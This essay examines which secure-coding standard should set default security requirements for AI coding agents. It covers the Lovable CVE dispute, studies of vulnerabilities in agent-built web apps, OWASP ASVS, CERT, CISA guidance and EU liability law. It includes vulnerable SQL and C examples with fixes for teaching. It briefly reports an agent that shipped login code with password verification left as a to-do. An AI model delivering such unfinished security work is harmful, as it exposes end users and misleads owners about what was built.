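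These results weaken the premise that published standards record what competent developers already do, at least if "competent" includes well-reviewed freelancers on a marketplace. They would also make it harder to argue in court that secure password storage is an established custom of the trade. But they don't show that secure storage is unreasonable to expect. In the 2019 study, freelancers who received the follow-up request sent a new version in a median of about three hours, and most of the new versions used hashing. Many had been able to do the work but didn't do it until asked. A few hadn't understood the problem and responded with Base64, which rewrites the password in different characters that anyone can convert back.

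An owner who judges by experience with freelancers should therefore expect an agent to leave security out unless asked to include it. But that would be an odd standard for agents, because the freelancers' main excuse was that clients should know what to request, and the shop's owner doesn't.

### What AI developers say

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out how the company wants its general-purpose models to behave, and counts attention to a user's unstated standards as part of being helpful. This is close to a default requirement, but it is a general principle, so someone still has to decide which standards apply to a given task. For example, a user who asks for an invoice page probably expects it to check that each invoice belongs to the person viewing it, but perhaps doesn't expect it to require a second login code. Anthropic also notes that the document doesn't fully fit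 some of its models for specialised uses.

The Open Source Security Foundation assumes the opposite, that users will have to ask. In August 2025 it published security instructions that users can give to their coding assistants (OpenSSF, 2025). The instructions include keeping passwords and keys out of the code, enforcing role-based access checks where appropriate, and keeping internal details out of error messages. All of these would suit the invoice page. But as with "Follow OWASP", users have to know they need such instructions before pasting them in.

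### The Lovable dispute

In 2025 there was a disagreement over who has to think about security in generated applications. Lovable is a platform where people build web applications by describing them. Palmer (2025), in *CVE-2025-48757*, reported that applications built there could expose their data because of how they controlled access to it.

The shop's invoice page runs on a server, and the program on the server decides what to fetch from the database. In the affected Lovable projects, each visitor's browser could send requests straight to the database, using a key that came with the page. The key was not a secret and gave no special privileges. Protection depended on row-level security, which means rules inside the database about the rows that each user may read or change. For the shop's invoices, such rules might look like this in PostgreSQL, the database system concerned, with the login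 functions of the hosting service Supabase:

```sql
ALTER TABLE invoices ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;

CREATE POLICY own_invoices ON invoices
  FOR SELECT
  USING (customer_id = auth.uid());
```

Like the ownership condition in the repaired Python function, the last line lets a logged-in customer read only the rows that carry their own identifier. Without adequate rules, an attacker could take the key from the page, skip the login and request whole tables. Palmer warned that this could reveal personal information and credentials, and that in some projects attackers could also insert or change data. Superblocks' *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) reports more than 170 exposed applications, although Superblocks sells a competing product and uses the article to promote it.

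*Statement on CVE-2025-48757* (2025) criticizes Lovable and urges it to notify its users and introduce secure defaults. It argues that coding agents can now set up databases and user permissions that used to take professionals days or weeks, and that without robust defaults they can produce vulnerabilities on the same scale. It warns that users who don't know good web development practice then endanger themselves and the people who use their applications.

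Lovable disputed that the flaw was its own. The US National Vulnerability Database's record, *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, is labeled "Disputed" and gives the company's reason that each customer "accepts a responsibility over protecting the data of their application". The record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), includes the same objection and lists a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

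Lovable is right that only the customer can say who should see what. Posts on a public noticeboard are meant for everyone, but a shop's invoices aren't, so a platform that sets access rules without asking will sometimes get them wrong. Palmer implicitly concedes this by describing the flaw as access rules that don't match the business logic, since the correct rules then depend on the application.

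A platform can start from a safe access rule without knowing the right one. If row-level security is on in PostgreSQL and no policy exists, ordinary users get no rows. The customer's new application would then show an empty page, which even a beginner would notice, and the agent would have to ask who may see the data. When the rules are too loose, the person who built the application sees nothing wrong.

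The responsibility that Lovable's customers accepted for data in general is also a poor waiver, because it doesn't show that they knew the tables might be open to strangers. The people whose details were in those tables hadn't agreed to anything. The critics therefore have the better argument about the default, though customers still have to supply the rule that replaces it.

Lovable's position and Anthropic's principle are in tension, but a company could consistently hold both. It could train a model to meet standards that users leave unstated and still refuse responsibility when the model fails. The training affects what the owner can reasonably predict, but an owner who hears only about the training could easily overestimate what they can claim once the company has refused responsibility.

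### The safety people are entitled to expect

The European Union's Product Liability Directive (*Directive 2024/2853*, 2024) requires manufacturers to compensate people for certain kinds of damage from defective products, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that other legislation, such as the Cyber Resilience Act, requires.

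The European Commission's original draft shows the thinking behind the test. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, it referred to what "the public at large" is entitled to expect in all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product. The injured person's own expectations are therefore not decisive, and someone who assumed that all software leaks has the same protection as someone who trusted it completely. A platform that advertises finished, secure applications to beginners would find it harder to argue that the public should have expected unfinished work.

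The directive replaces a 1985 law and settles an old doubt about whether software counts as a product. *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*, a chart by Pliauskaite (2024) for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, lists stand-alone software, software used as an online service, and AI systems among the products the directive covers. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). The new rules apply to products that come onto the market after that date, so they don't cover an application built on Lovable in 2025.

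It is less clear who the manufacturer of a generated application would be. DataGuidance, a legal information service, points out that the directive treats developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers. The definition also includes anyone who has a product designed or puts their own name on it. An AI company is thus the manufacturer of its agent, but a person who has the agent build an application and offers it to the public under their own name may well be the manufacturer of the application. Courts will have to decide how far a fault in the application is also a defect in the agent that wrote it.

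Only individuals can claim under the directive, so the shop could not do so if it is a company. The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that people don't use for professional purposes. A family might therefore have a claim if an attacker got into a generated photo album app and deleted their pictures. A breach of privacy is not enough by itself, so if a stranger only read a customer's bill, the customer would have no claim under this directive, although data protection law may help.

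The directive does not cover the owner's loss of business either. To recover it, the owner would have to rely on a contract or prove fault under national law, since the directive leaves such claims in place. A contract claim would depend on the terms on which the vendor supplied the agent and on whatever responsibility the owner accepted when signing up.

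## Coding patterns and design decisions

A court can't hold anybody liable for the invoice page until somebody notices what is wrong with it, and one of its two mistakes is easier to notice than the other. A programmer who knows nothing about the shop can see that the line joining a visitor's input into an SQL command is wrong. After fixing that line, the same programmer can see that any visitor can open any invoice, but can't tell whether the owner minds.

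The joined query is a pattern-level weakness, which means that it is visible in a few lines of code. The missing ownership check is a design-level weakness, which means that a decision is missing or wrong, in this case about who may read which record. If a town council used the same code to publish its bills, leaving out the ownership check would be correct, but the joined query would be as dangerous as it is in the shop.

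A missing safeguard can still be a pattern-level weakness. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) studied 63,684 programs that 12 models wrote for 899 tasks, and found that the typical security failure is an omission, such as hashing a password without a salt. A reviewer can object to that without knowing anything about the website's owner, because the same rule applies to every website that stores passwords. Static scanners still did badly on omissions, reporting the right weakness in only 15% of the insecure programs. Results were worst on tasks whose security tests enforced a requirement that the prompt never stated, where every method that judged the code alone did poorly.

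### What makes a requirement checkable

A requirement is easiest to check if it has a local criterion, meaning that a reviewer can decide whether code complies by reading a limited piece of it. "Never join input into an SQL command" has a local criterion, but the ownership requirement doesn't, even after the owner has stated it, because the check could be in code that runs before every page or in the database, as with row-level security. The function that displays the invoice can therefore be safe even if it has no ownership condition.

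A known safe alternative also helps. Not every query built by joining strings is exploitable, but a reviewer can require parameterized queries everywhere without finding out who uses each script. A blanket rule doesn't work for ownership checks, because adding one to the town council's page would break it.

Finally, the reviewer should not need to know the owner's intentions. Many requirements only partly meet this condition, because any reviewer can check one part, but another part depends on a value or list the owner has to supply.

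Deserialization, the conversion of stored data back into a program's objects, is closer to a coding pattern than a design decision. If the shop saves a half-finished order in the customer's browser and later restores it with Python's `pickle.loads`, an attacker can prepare data that runs a command on the server as the function loads it. The call is easy to spot and can safely be replaced with JSON, which holds only plain data. OWASP's *Application Security Verification Standard* (ASVS) bans insecure methods of deserialization only for untrusted input, so a reviewer may have to trace the data through several files, but its source can usually be found in the program and its setup.

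Securing requests that the server makes to arbitrary addresses depends more on the owner. Suppose business customers can add a logo to their invoices by entering its web address, which the shop's server uses to fetch the picture. In an attack called server-side request forgery, an attacker enters the address of an internal administration page that only the server can reach. ASVS requires a list of permitted protocols, domains, paths and ports. A reviewer can see that the list is missing but not what belongs on it. If customers keep their logos on many different sites, no list of domains will work, and the agent might do better to let them upload the picture.

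A rate limit, which caps how often somebody may do something, still needs a number, and the right number depends on the user. A customer opens a few invoices a month, while a bookkeeper may open several hundred in an afternoon. Once somebody has chosen the number, code can enforce it, though people get that wrong too. *What's New in ASVS v5* (Yardeni, 2026) demonstrates a limiter for one-time login codes that let through 47 of 50 attempts despite a limit of five. The program read, checked and updated the counter in separate steps, so it checked attempts that arrived together against a count that was still low.

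Error messages can belong to either type. A page that prints the database's own error text has a pattern-level weakness, which is fixed by showing the visitor a general message and logging the details. The message "There is no account with this email address" is harder to judge. It saves customers some trouble and reveals little on the shop's login page, but on a clinic's login page it lets anyone find out who is a patient.

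### How standards draw the line

The Software Engineering Institute (SEI) applies a similar test when it decides which CERT guidelines to call rules. Violating a rule must be likely to cause a defect, and it must be possible to confirm a violation. The rule also must not rely on annotations in the code or on assumptions.

In an SEI page from an earlier version of the standard, this last condition instead requires a "denumerable" set of circumstances in which breaking the rule is necessary for correct behaviour. In practice, this means that the exceptions can be listed. "Let customers open only their own invoices" would probably fail under either wording. It assumes that the invoices are private, and only the owner could list the exceptions, such as the bookkeeper or an outside accountant.

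In the CERT standards, a guideline that would improve security but fails one of the conditions for a rule becomes a recommendation. A recommendation can therefore be as important as a rule. The ownership check, for example, could only be a recommendation, although leaving it out exposes every customer. Tools may not catch every violation of a rule, either. SEI warns that most automated analyses of C are neither sound nor complete, so they miss some violations and raise false alarms.

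ISO/IEC TS 17961, a set of secure coding rules for C from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is more selective. According to SEI, it includes only rules that static analysis can enforce without too many false alarms. Analyzer vendors had previously chosen which errors to look for, so coverage of important problems was uneven. According to ISO's summary (2013), each rule comes with faulty examples, which an analyzer should flag, and correct examples, which it should not. The joined and parameterized queries would make a good pair of examples in a similar standard for Python. Nobody could write such a pair for the ownership check from the page's code alone, because the shop's faulty page and the council's correct page have identical code.

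ISO/IEC 5055 measures software quality by using static analysis to count weaknesses in source code that affect security, reliability, performance efficiency and maintainability. *ISO 5055* (2021), from the Consortium for Information and Software Quality (CISQ), describes the standard as the first from ISO to measure qualities such as security directly from the internal structure of software. CISQ developed the method and says its experts included only weaknesses severe enough that developers need to remove them.

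Software buyers can use such a count to compare two releases or set a maximum. ISO (2021) notes that outsourcing contracts already relied on measures of this kind before an international standard existed. But the count includes only what the analysis can recognise, so it could miss a page that lets customers read each other's bills.

ASVS 5.0 also covers design-level weaknesses. Where the policy is unknown, it requires somebody to write it down. At level 1, OWASP requires documentation that defines who may use which functions and data (V8.1.1) and, separately, access checks in the application itself (V8.2.2). Level 2 also requires business limits to be documented (V2.1.3) and implemented as documented (V2.3.2), and the time after which an inactive user has to log in again must follow "documented security decisions" (V7.3.1).

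Yardeni, who belongs to the ASVS working group, says that version 5 dropped architectural requirements to concentrate on properties of the application. The group asked whether an application is "specifically less secure" if it doesn't satisfy a requirement. Version 5 still requires documentation, although a document doesn't protect anyone by itself. Without documentation, a tester who finds that customer 17 can open customer 18's bill doesn't know whether to report it. SoftwareMill's *What's New in ASVS 5.0* points out that the standard now explicitly calls for access to internal material and treats testing from the outside as insufficient. An owner who gives a coding agent a one-sentence prompt won't supply that material, so the agent would have to draft it.

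### Bugs, flaws and safe frameworks

The distinction is older than coding agents. Gary McGraw, a software security specialist, called implementation mistakes "bugs" and design mistakes "flaws", and estimated that each accounted for about half of security problems. In 2014 the IEEE Center for Secure Design, a group of specialists from industry and universities, argued that the field paid too much attention to bugs and published advice on avoiding ten common design flaws. This included authorizing users after authenticating them, a step missing from an invoice page that only requires a login.

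Another item is to keep data strictly separate from control instructions. This covers SQL injection, which most programmers would call a bug. It is a bug, because somebody wrote a bad line, but it also results from choosing a way to query the database that accepts such lines. If every query in the codebase had to go through a library that takes commands and data separately, nobody could make this mistake by accident.

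Advocates of safe frameworks extend this reasoning to access control. A framework is ready-made code on which developers build an application, and it can settle some design questions in advance. Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, describes systems that deny access by default, where every new endpoint (an address at which the program accepts requests) stays locked until a developer writes a rule that opens it. In an invented framework of this kind, the invoice page might begin like this:

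```python
@app.get("/invoice")
@allow(role="customer")
def show_invoice():
    ...
```

If the second line is missing, nobody can open the page. Even a simple tool can list all the pages that have such a line and the roles each page admits, so part of the design question has become a coding pattern.

The page above still leaks because customers 17 and 18 have the same role. MITRE warns that role-based access control may not protect users from others with the same role. In its example, a medical records database may restrict access to one database user, although only the patient and the patient's doctor should see each record.

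A framework could also close this gap by making `current_user.invoices.find(number)` the only permitted way to fetch an invoice. Any direct query of the invoice table would then be a visible violation. Somebody would still have to decide that invoices belong to customers and that the bookkeeper is an exception, but developers wouldn't have to remember that decision on every page. This is a strong reason for agents to build on such frameworks, provided they use them as intended.

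### What agent-built applications get wrong

*Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* provides the largest body of evidence on finished applications. The researchers searched GitHub for traces of Claude Code and Lovable. They kept 9,041 applications in which AI had made the first commit and at least 90% of both the commits and the lines of code. About 96% were web applications, and 984 of those were online. The researchers randomly sampled 200 of the 984.

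Two AI auditors each examined every application with two sets of security instructions. The researchers merged duplicates among the 11,150 raw reports and kept those where they confirmed that AI had introduced the problem, leaving 2,125 candidates. Another agent tested whether an attacker could exploit each candidate, partly by sending harmless requests to the live website, and 1,287 remained. Two of the researchers then reviewed these independently and accepted the 1,186 that both considered exploitable. To check for missed vulnerabilities, two outside specialists audited 20 applications without seeing the results and found nothing that the AI auditors had overlooked.

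Of the 200 applications, 182 had at least one vulnerability. The researchers rated about two thirds of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. By OWASP Top 10 category, they were distributed as follows:

| Category | Vulnerabilities | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 | 64% |
| Injection | 199 | 54% |
| Authentication failures | 176 | 51.5% |
| Cryptographic failures | 112 | 36.5% |
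| Security misconfiguration | 108 | 36.5% |
| Supply chain failures | 73 | 28% |
| Logging failures | 64 | 28.5% |
| Insecure design | 62 | 25% |
| Mishandled exceptions | 41 | 16% |
| Data integrity failures | 12 | 6% |

The categories can't confirm or refute McGraw's estimate of an even split, because design-level weaknesses aren't confined to the insecure design category, which makes up about 5% of the total. The missing ownership check, for example, would count as broken access control. That category and authentication failures together make up 43%, but not all of those weaknesses are design-level. One application had an error any reviewer could recognize: the agent had left a note in the login code to add password verification later, and the live site let people in without it.

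The researchers also looked for the cause of each vulnerability and attributed 658 of the 1,186 to "hidden security rules", requirements that safe code has to meet but that the user didn't state. Their examples are hashing passwords, validating input before it reaches a sensitive operation, and enforcing security checks on the server. These are mostly general rules that an agent could apply without asking anyone, which gives some support to the idea of default requirements. The attribution is less certain than the count of vulnerabilities because the researchers inferred causes from code, comments and commit histories, which seldom preserve what the user typed.

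The sample consists of public code from users of two tools, and one of the auditors was itself Claude Code. The study has no matched group of applications written by people, so it can't show whether agents do worse than human developers. It does show that serious vulnerabilities are common in agent-built applications that people have put online.

Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* (2026) reports on a smaller study by DryRun Security. DryRun had Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini each build a website for tracking children's allergies and an online racing game, from specifications without security guidance. The agents delivered their work in 30 pull requests, which are batches of changes submitted for review. DryRun scanned the work and reported 143 security issues, with at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests.

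DryRun sells code review, used its own product to find the issues, and recommends that kind of analysis. The total of 143 issues also overstates the problems in the finished applications. According to Help Net Security, the final scans of the six versions found 53 issues in total, and the allergy website had nine before the agents began.

All three agents produced broken access control in both applications, mostly by allowing sensitive or destructive operations without a login. All three versions of the game accepted scores and balances from the player's browser without checking them on the server, so players could give themselves any score or balance. Every version of both applications included rate-limiting code, but no agent connected it to the application. In all three versions of the game, the agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but did not apply it to the WebSocket,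 the connection that stays open for live communication.

In cases like the last one, the policy does exist, because the agent has already put it into the code. The study of vibe-coded applications attributes 110 vulnerabilities to protection that agents applied in one place but not in others. In one application, the agent added a key check for new endpoints but left 11 older ones open. A reviewer can question such a gap by comparing the endpoints, without consulting the owner. Some endpoints may be open on purpose, but an unexplained difference is worth checking.

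### Acting on an unstated policy

If the project has no access policy, the agent's code will still set one. OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet* explains that an application always either permits or denies a request for access, even if nobody has thought about the rule. The agent can ask the owner, choose the restrictive option or record its assumption, and it will often make sense to combine these.

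OWASP recommends denying access by default. On the invoice page, this means that only the customer a bill belongs to can open it. If that is too strict, the bookkeeper soon notices, just as users notice when Lovable's database rules are too strict. But restricting access isn't always safer. On a website for children's allergies, shutting out the babysitter could do more harm than letting in one relative too many. Rate limits have no obvious restrictive setting, since a limit low enough to stop every attacker would also stop the bookkeeper at the end of the month.

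Asking the owner is better than guessing when a wrong guess could hurt somebody or would be hard to undo. The question should be about the business, because the owner can answer "Should anyone besides the customer be able to open an invoice, for example a bookkeeper?" but probably not "Do you need object-level authorization?" If the owner is unavailable, the agent can build the restrictive version and put the question in its reply.

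Recording the assumption helps whoever works on the code next. Yardeni recommends sorting every risk before writing any code into those that the software will address and those that the business accepts and documents. An agent can draft this list, but a risk counts as accepted only once the owner has read about it and agreed. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck*, written by a security consultancy, observes that reviewers of AI-written business logic first have to work out what a change was supposed to do. For changes that touch access rights or payments, it advises documenting the intended rules and adding at least one negative test, which tries something that should fail. For the invoice page, the test could be:

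```python
def test_other_customers_invoice_stays_closed():
    log_in(customer=17)
    page = client.get("/invoice?number=1043")  # belongs to customer 18
    assert page.status_code == 404             # "not found"
```

This test fails if somebody later removes the ownership condition, so it automatically checks a decision that was previously invisible. However, it enforces the agent's assumption even if that assumption is wrong. For example, customers 17 and 18 might be two branches of one company that want to see each other's bills. The agent should therefore also state the rule in words in its reply to the owner, so that the owner can correct it.

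## Which standard should set the default

An agent can ask about its assumptions, or write them down, only if it knows which questions to consider for a page like the shop's. A published standard can supply those questions, but the candidates differ so much that the choice of standard determines whether the agent's list includes the ownership check.

### Six criteria

A default binds people who never chose it, so developers in general should accept it as reasonable. It has to fit the kind of software, since rules for C don't help with a page written in Python. Somebody must be able to check whether code complies, and compliance should take little effort compared with the work the user asked for, or users will waive the standard entirely. The standard should also be current and cover the harms that matter, which for the shop means both strangers reading bills and attackers emptying the database.

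No candidate does well on all six. The ratings for acceptance and cost below are rough judgements.

| Candidate | Acceptance | Fit | Checkability | Cost for a small project | Latest edition | Missing ownership check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE Top 25 | Wide, as a ranking | Most software | Varies by entry | Low to moderate | December 2025 | Covered, in 24th place |
| OWASP Top 10 | Very wide, for awareness | Web applications | Poor | Hard to say, as the categories are open-ended | 2025 | Inside a broad category |
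| ASVS Level 1 | Moderate | Web applications | Good | Moderate | May 2025 | Covered |
| ASVS Level 2 | Moderate | Web applications with more at stake | Good, given documentation | High | May 2025 | Covered |
| ASVS Level 3 | Mostly specialists | Banking and the like | Needs experts | Very high | May 2025 | Covered |
| CERT rules | Good among C and C++ developers | A few languages | Good, by design | Low for new code | Updated online | Not covered |
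| SSDF | Good among large suppliers | Organisations | Through records of the process | High | 2022, with a 2025 draft | Not covered directly |

The OWASP Top 10 is the best known of these, and OWASP calls it "the reference standard" for the most critical risks to web applications. But OWASP also calls it a bare minimum for coding or testing. It rated the 2021 edition only occasionally suitable for design work or unit testing, and recommended ASVS for all of these uses.

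OWASP's reason is that the Top 10 describes risks, which aren't necessarily easy to test. For example, a tool can detect that a program keeps no logs, but perhaps not whether existing logs would record a serious breach. OWASP therefore discourages vendors from claiming that a tool covers the whole list. The categories have also grown, and NVISO points out that half of those in the 2025 edition cover more than 30 CWE entries each, although OWASP originally meant the list to name vulnerabilities that need immediate repair. An agent told to "meet the Top 10" could claim success after almost any amount of work. The list is more useful for finding gaps in another standard, since a default that ignores access control, OWASP's first category, clearly leaves out too much.

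### A short list of forbidden weaknesses

Lawyers have argued about a similar choice for years, because a law that holds software companies liable for insecure products has to define "insecure". *The Problem of Liability Overexposure for Software* (Musser, 2025) reports that US advocates of such a law have spent most of their energy on this definition.

Dempsey, in *Standards for Software Liability*, proposes a floor of definite rules about the product. According to Resilient Cyber's *Software*, a newsletter article summarising the proposal, a company that broke these rules would be liable if somebody exploited the resulting flaw and caused real damage. For other flaws, courts would ask whether the product was defective, as they do with cars, and a company that had followed a sound development process would not be liable for flaws that are hard to detect. Dempsey would assemble the floor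 from existing lists, including MITRE's. Resilient Cyber notes that he also considers the OWASP Top Ten, which is probably too vague for the purpose.

Schneier's *On Software Liabilities* (2024) supports the idea of a floor by analogy with restaurants, which are responsible for some dangers in their food even though they cannot eliminate all of them. SQL injection is an obvious candidate for the floor. CISA's *Secure by Design Alert* notes that others have called such vulnerabilities "unforgivable" since at least 2007. Dark Reading's *Proposal Would Hold Software Developers Accountable For Security Bugs* (2010) describes an earlier attempt to give a list of unacceptable flaws legal force. MITRE, US government agencies and the training organisation SANS wanted developers of custom software to be liable for insecure code, and procurement experts recommended contract language to go with that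 year's Top 25.

The closest thing to a ready-made floor is CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025). It has 13 items, of which eight concern properties of the product, two concern security features and three concern the manufacturer's policies. Several would suit a coding agent very well:

- putting user input directly into an SQL query or an operating system command
- shipping a product with a default password that everyone shares
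- leaving passwords or keys in the source code
- using outdated cryptography, such as the hash function MD5

CISA and the FBI wrote the bad practices list for manufacturers that supply critical infrastructure. Some items, such as publishing a policy on how outsiders may report vulnerabilities, make little sense for one shop. The list is not binding, but *CISA updates bad practices guide for product security based on stakeholder input* (Livesay, 2025) describes it as controversial and says stakeholders think it could lead to liability.

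Jeff Williams, who drafted OWASP's contract annex and helped create the Top 10, rejects Dempsey's floor as unworkable. In comments that Resilient Cyber reproduces, he says that every type of vulnerability has instances ranging from "completely obvious to insanely complex", and that he finds it hard to blame a developer for the complex ones. This is a serious problem for a court deciding afterwards who pays, but it matters less to an agent choosing how to write the code. If the agent always passes values to the database separately from the command, it avoids both obvious and obscure injection flaws without having to tell them apart. Weaknesses that no such simple habit prevents are harder to put on the list.

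The bigger problem for the shop is that none of the list's 13 items concerns missing authorization, so an invoice page without the ownership check could satisfy all of them. CISA and the FBI warn that a practice isn't acceptable just because it isn't on the list. A set of minimum requirements can therefore serve as the part of the default that applies everywhere, but a web application needs additional requirements.

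### A bar that rises with the risk

ASVS is broader and allows stricter requirements where the risks are greater. OWASP's *ASVS の使い方*, the Japanese version of its chapter on using the standard, explains that the working group assigned requirements to levels for version 5 by weighing how much each one reduces risk against the effort of implementing it. Level 1 mostly contains first-line defences against common attacks. Level 2 covers less common attacks or more complicated protection, and Level 3 covers additional layers of defence and controls that are difficult to build.

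The working group also wanted Level 1 to be achievable. The old Level 1 had more than 120 requirements, and organisations tended to give up before they started or to implement a few and never reach the level. The group aimed for about 70, which meant hard choices about what to leave out. Level 3 grew instead, from about 20 additional requirements to about 90, according to SoftwareMill.

The work required is still an objection. NCC Group's *Improving your application security with the OWASP ASVS*, written about an edition with 260 requirements, reports that a full test would take person-months and that most of the security firm's clients use only a small subset. An agent can quickly write the code for many of these requirements, but somebody still has to check it and live with features such as extra login steps.

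Somebody also has to pick a level before a graded standard can serve as a default. OWASP leaves this to the organisation, which should consider how sensitive the application is and what its users expect. It suggests that a young company with little sensitive data may find Level 1 sufficient, while a bank would struggle to justify less than Level 3 for online banking. The shop's owner has never heard of the levels, but the agent could choose one from facts in the project. A database of names, addresses and purchases that customers reach over the internet calls for at least Level 1, and medical records or the power to move money call for a higher level. The agent should state this choice, as it should any other assumption.

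### Judging the process

Another school would judge the development process. Lipner (2024), in *Incentives for Improving Software Security*, argues that liability is the wrong approach and that vendors should instead be open about how they develop software. Governments have liked this idea because a process standard such as SSDF applies to any product. The 2023 US cybersecurity strategy, quoted in Techdirt's *Move Over, Software Developers*, named SSDF as a source for rules that would protect careful companies from liability. Choi, in *NIST's Software Un-Standards*, describes a similar 2018 law in Ohio, which relies mainly on NIST standards to shield companies from data breach lawsuits.

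Dempsey objects that a supplier can follow every practice and still produce an insecure product. He gives process a smaller role, as a defence for flaws above the floor. That role seems right for SSDF with coding agents too. The company that develops or deploys an agent can use the framework to decide who reviews the agent's work and how to handle vulnerabilities after release. But an agent could generate impressive records of a review that missed the ownership check.

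### A building code for software

The computer scientist Carl Landwehr wants software to have something like the building codes that help prevent fires. *A Building Code for Building Code* (Landwehr, 2013) presents the idea as a way to apply the lessons of forty years of research. In a later article, *We Need a Building Code For Building Code*, he compares security staff to firefighters in a medieval town whose builders keep adding firetraps.

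Landwehr thinks a building code for software could succeed where government regulation has had little effect. Builders and architects write building codes themselves, and governments adopt them afterwards, so the software industry could start without waiting for a law. He also thinks inspection must be fairly simple, and would exclude any requirement that only intensive expert review can verify, because there wouldn't be enough reviewers. He would accept evidence that a developer used a particular language and set of tools, since an inspector can check it quickly.

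In November 2014, forty people from industry, research and government met in New Orleans to draft a building code for medical device software. Landwehr (2015), in *Workshop to Develop a Building Code and Research Agenda*, reports that they concentrated on implementation errors, which they considered the main source of exploited vulnerabilities. The draft covers malicious input and cryptographic mistakes, for example, but leaves design, including authentication and authorization, to others.

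Landwehr concedes that building codes are long, sometimes require outdated technology and sometimes need waivers. For agents, a more important limitation is that his proposed code starts with implementation flaws and does not cover authorization. Broken access control was the largest category of flaws in the study of 200 agent-built applications, so his code would miss much of what went wrong there. Expert review may also be less of a bottleneck than it was in 2015, because AI auditors can now do much of it, as they did in that study. A building code for agents could therefore include some requirements that Landwehr had to leave out.

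### Making the mistake hard to write

Google uses safe frameworks in its own code. Christoph Kern of Google argues in *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (2024) that people will always make some mistakes if a program has thousands of places to make them. Google's database query functions therefore accept only commands that the programmer wrote out in the program, and the compiler rejects any command that contains a visitor's input.

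Python offers something similar. The shop could send all its queries through one function:

```python
from typing import LiteralString

def run_query(command: LiteralString, values: tuple = ()):
    return db.execute(command, values)
```

A type checker that supports `LiteralString`, such as Pyright, checks before the code runs that the text of a database command comes only from the program itself. It would report an error if the agent joined the invoice number into the command, but not if the agent passed the number separately as a value. The reviewer then only needs to confirm that the check ran and that no page queries the database another way.

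Changing the programming language can remove a much larger class of mistakes. A C program can read or write past the end of a piece of memory, an error that memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent in ordinary code. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%, as its developers wrote more of the new code in memory-safe languages.

This approach only prevents mistakes for which somebody has already built a safe library. It also needs investment that a large company can spread over thousands of developers, and a team with old code may have no safe library to use. And `run_query` will run a correct query for an invoice that the user has no right to see. Safe libraries are best regarded as the easiest way to comply with a standard, because they don't determine what the standard should contain.

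### What regulators and the card industry already require

Some businesses already have to meet a secure coding standard. The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) binds those that handle card data, usually through their contracts with banks and payment companies. Requirement 6.2.4 of version 4.0.1 requires developers of custom software to use methods that prevent or mitigate common attacks. The requirement covers injection, attacks on data structures, weak use of cryptography, abuse of business logic, attempts to bypass access controls, and any other vulnerability the business has ranked as high risk. The card industry's list is short but includes both of the invoice page's mistakes, and developers can choose their own methods.

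The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, reached a similar position on SQL injection without a coding standard. In 2003 it accused the clothing company Guess, which had told customers that it stored their data in encrypted form, of failing to protect its website against commonly known attacks. An attacker had used SQL injection to read customers' credit card numbers. In a 2006 case against CardSystems, a payment processor, the FTC alleged that failing to use simple, cheap and readily available defences against such attacks was an unfair practice in itself, without relying on a broken promise. Both companies settled, so no court ruled on the theory, but the FTC treated protection against SQL injection as something customers need not ask for, partly because it is well known and costs little.

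The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847) applies to hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU, with exceptions such as medical devices, which have their own rules. A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it reaches the market, and it must be suitably protected against unauthorised access. It must also come with a secure configuration by default, unless the manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. Because it can be waived in that case, this last requirement is a default in the sense used here.

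Under the EU Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents since 11 September 2026, and most other duties apply from 11 December 2027. The act states its essential requirements in general terms and leaves the technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the European Commission has published a reference to a harmonised standard, authorities presume that a product that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. In 2025 the Commission asked the European standards organisations for 41 standards, with deadlines from August 2026 to October 2027. An agent working on a product covered by the act should look for the standard that applies to it, because OWASP and CERT documents don't create this presumption.

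Techdirt objects to laws that tell people how to write code and doubts that such laws would be constitutional in the United States. This objection applies only weakly to a default that the user can waive.

### Three requests, three standards

The short minimum standard is enough for the private script that adds up last month's invoices on the owner's laptop, because that standard covers both the query built by joining strings and the database password in the code. ASVS is for web applications and would add nothing useful. The items on CISA's list about logs and multi-factor login wouldn't help either, since the script has one user and no login.

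ASVS 5.0 Level 1 is a better default for the invoice page. It covers the joined query under "Injection Prevention", listed as section V1.2 in OWASP's *ASVS Index*. It also includes the ownership check and the documented access rules.

Level 1 isn't quite enough, because it doesn't include the generic error message that hides query details from visitors. OWASP puts that at Level 2 (V16.5.1), although it takes only a few lines of code. An agent should therefore start from Level 1 and add the Level 2 measures that take almost no effort and don't inconvenience anyone. It should add the rest of Level 2 only if the data requires it. If the page also takes card numbers, PCI DSS applies as well, and the agent would do better to suggest a payment provider that keeps the numbers off the shop's server.

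The third request comes from a company that makes heating controllers. It wants a function in C that stores a reading from a wireless sensor, whose messages begin with one byte giving the length of the reading:

```c
void save_reading(const uint8_t *msg, size_t len)
{
    uint8_t reading[32];
    memcpy(reading, msg + 1, msg[0]);
    store(reading, msg[0]);
}
```

The function works with every honest sensor. But an attacker can send a message that gives a length of 200, and `memcpy` then writes far past the 32 bytes set aside for the reading. In the worst case the attacker gains control of the device. The CERT rule ARR38-C prohibits calls like this, and the repair goes before the copy:

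```c
    if (len == 0 || msg[0] > len - 1 || msg[0] > sizeof reading)
        return;
```

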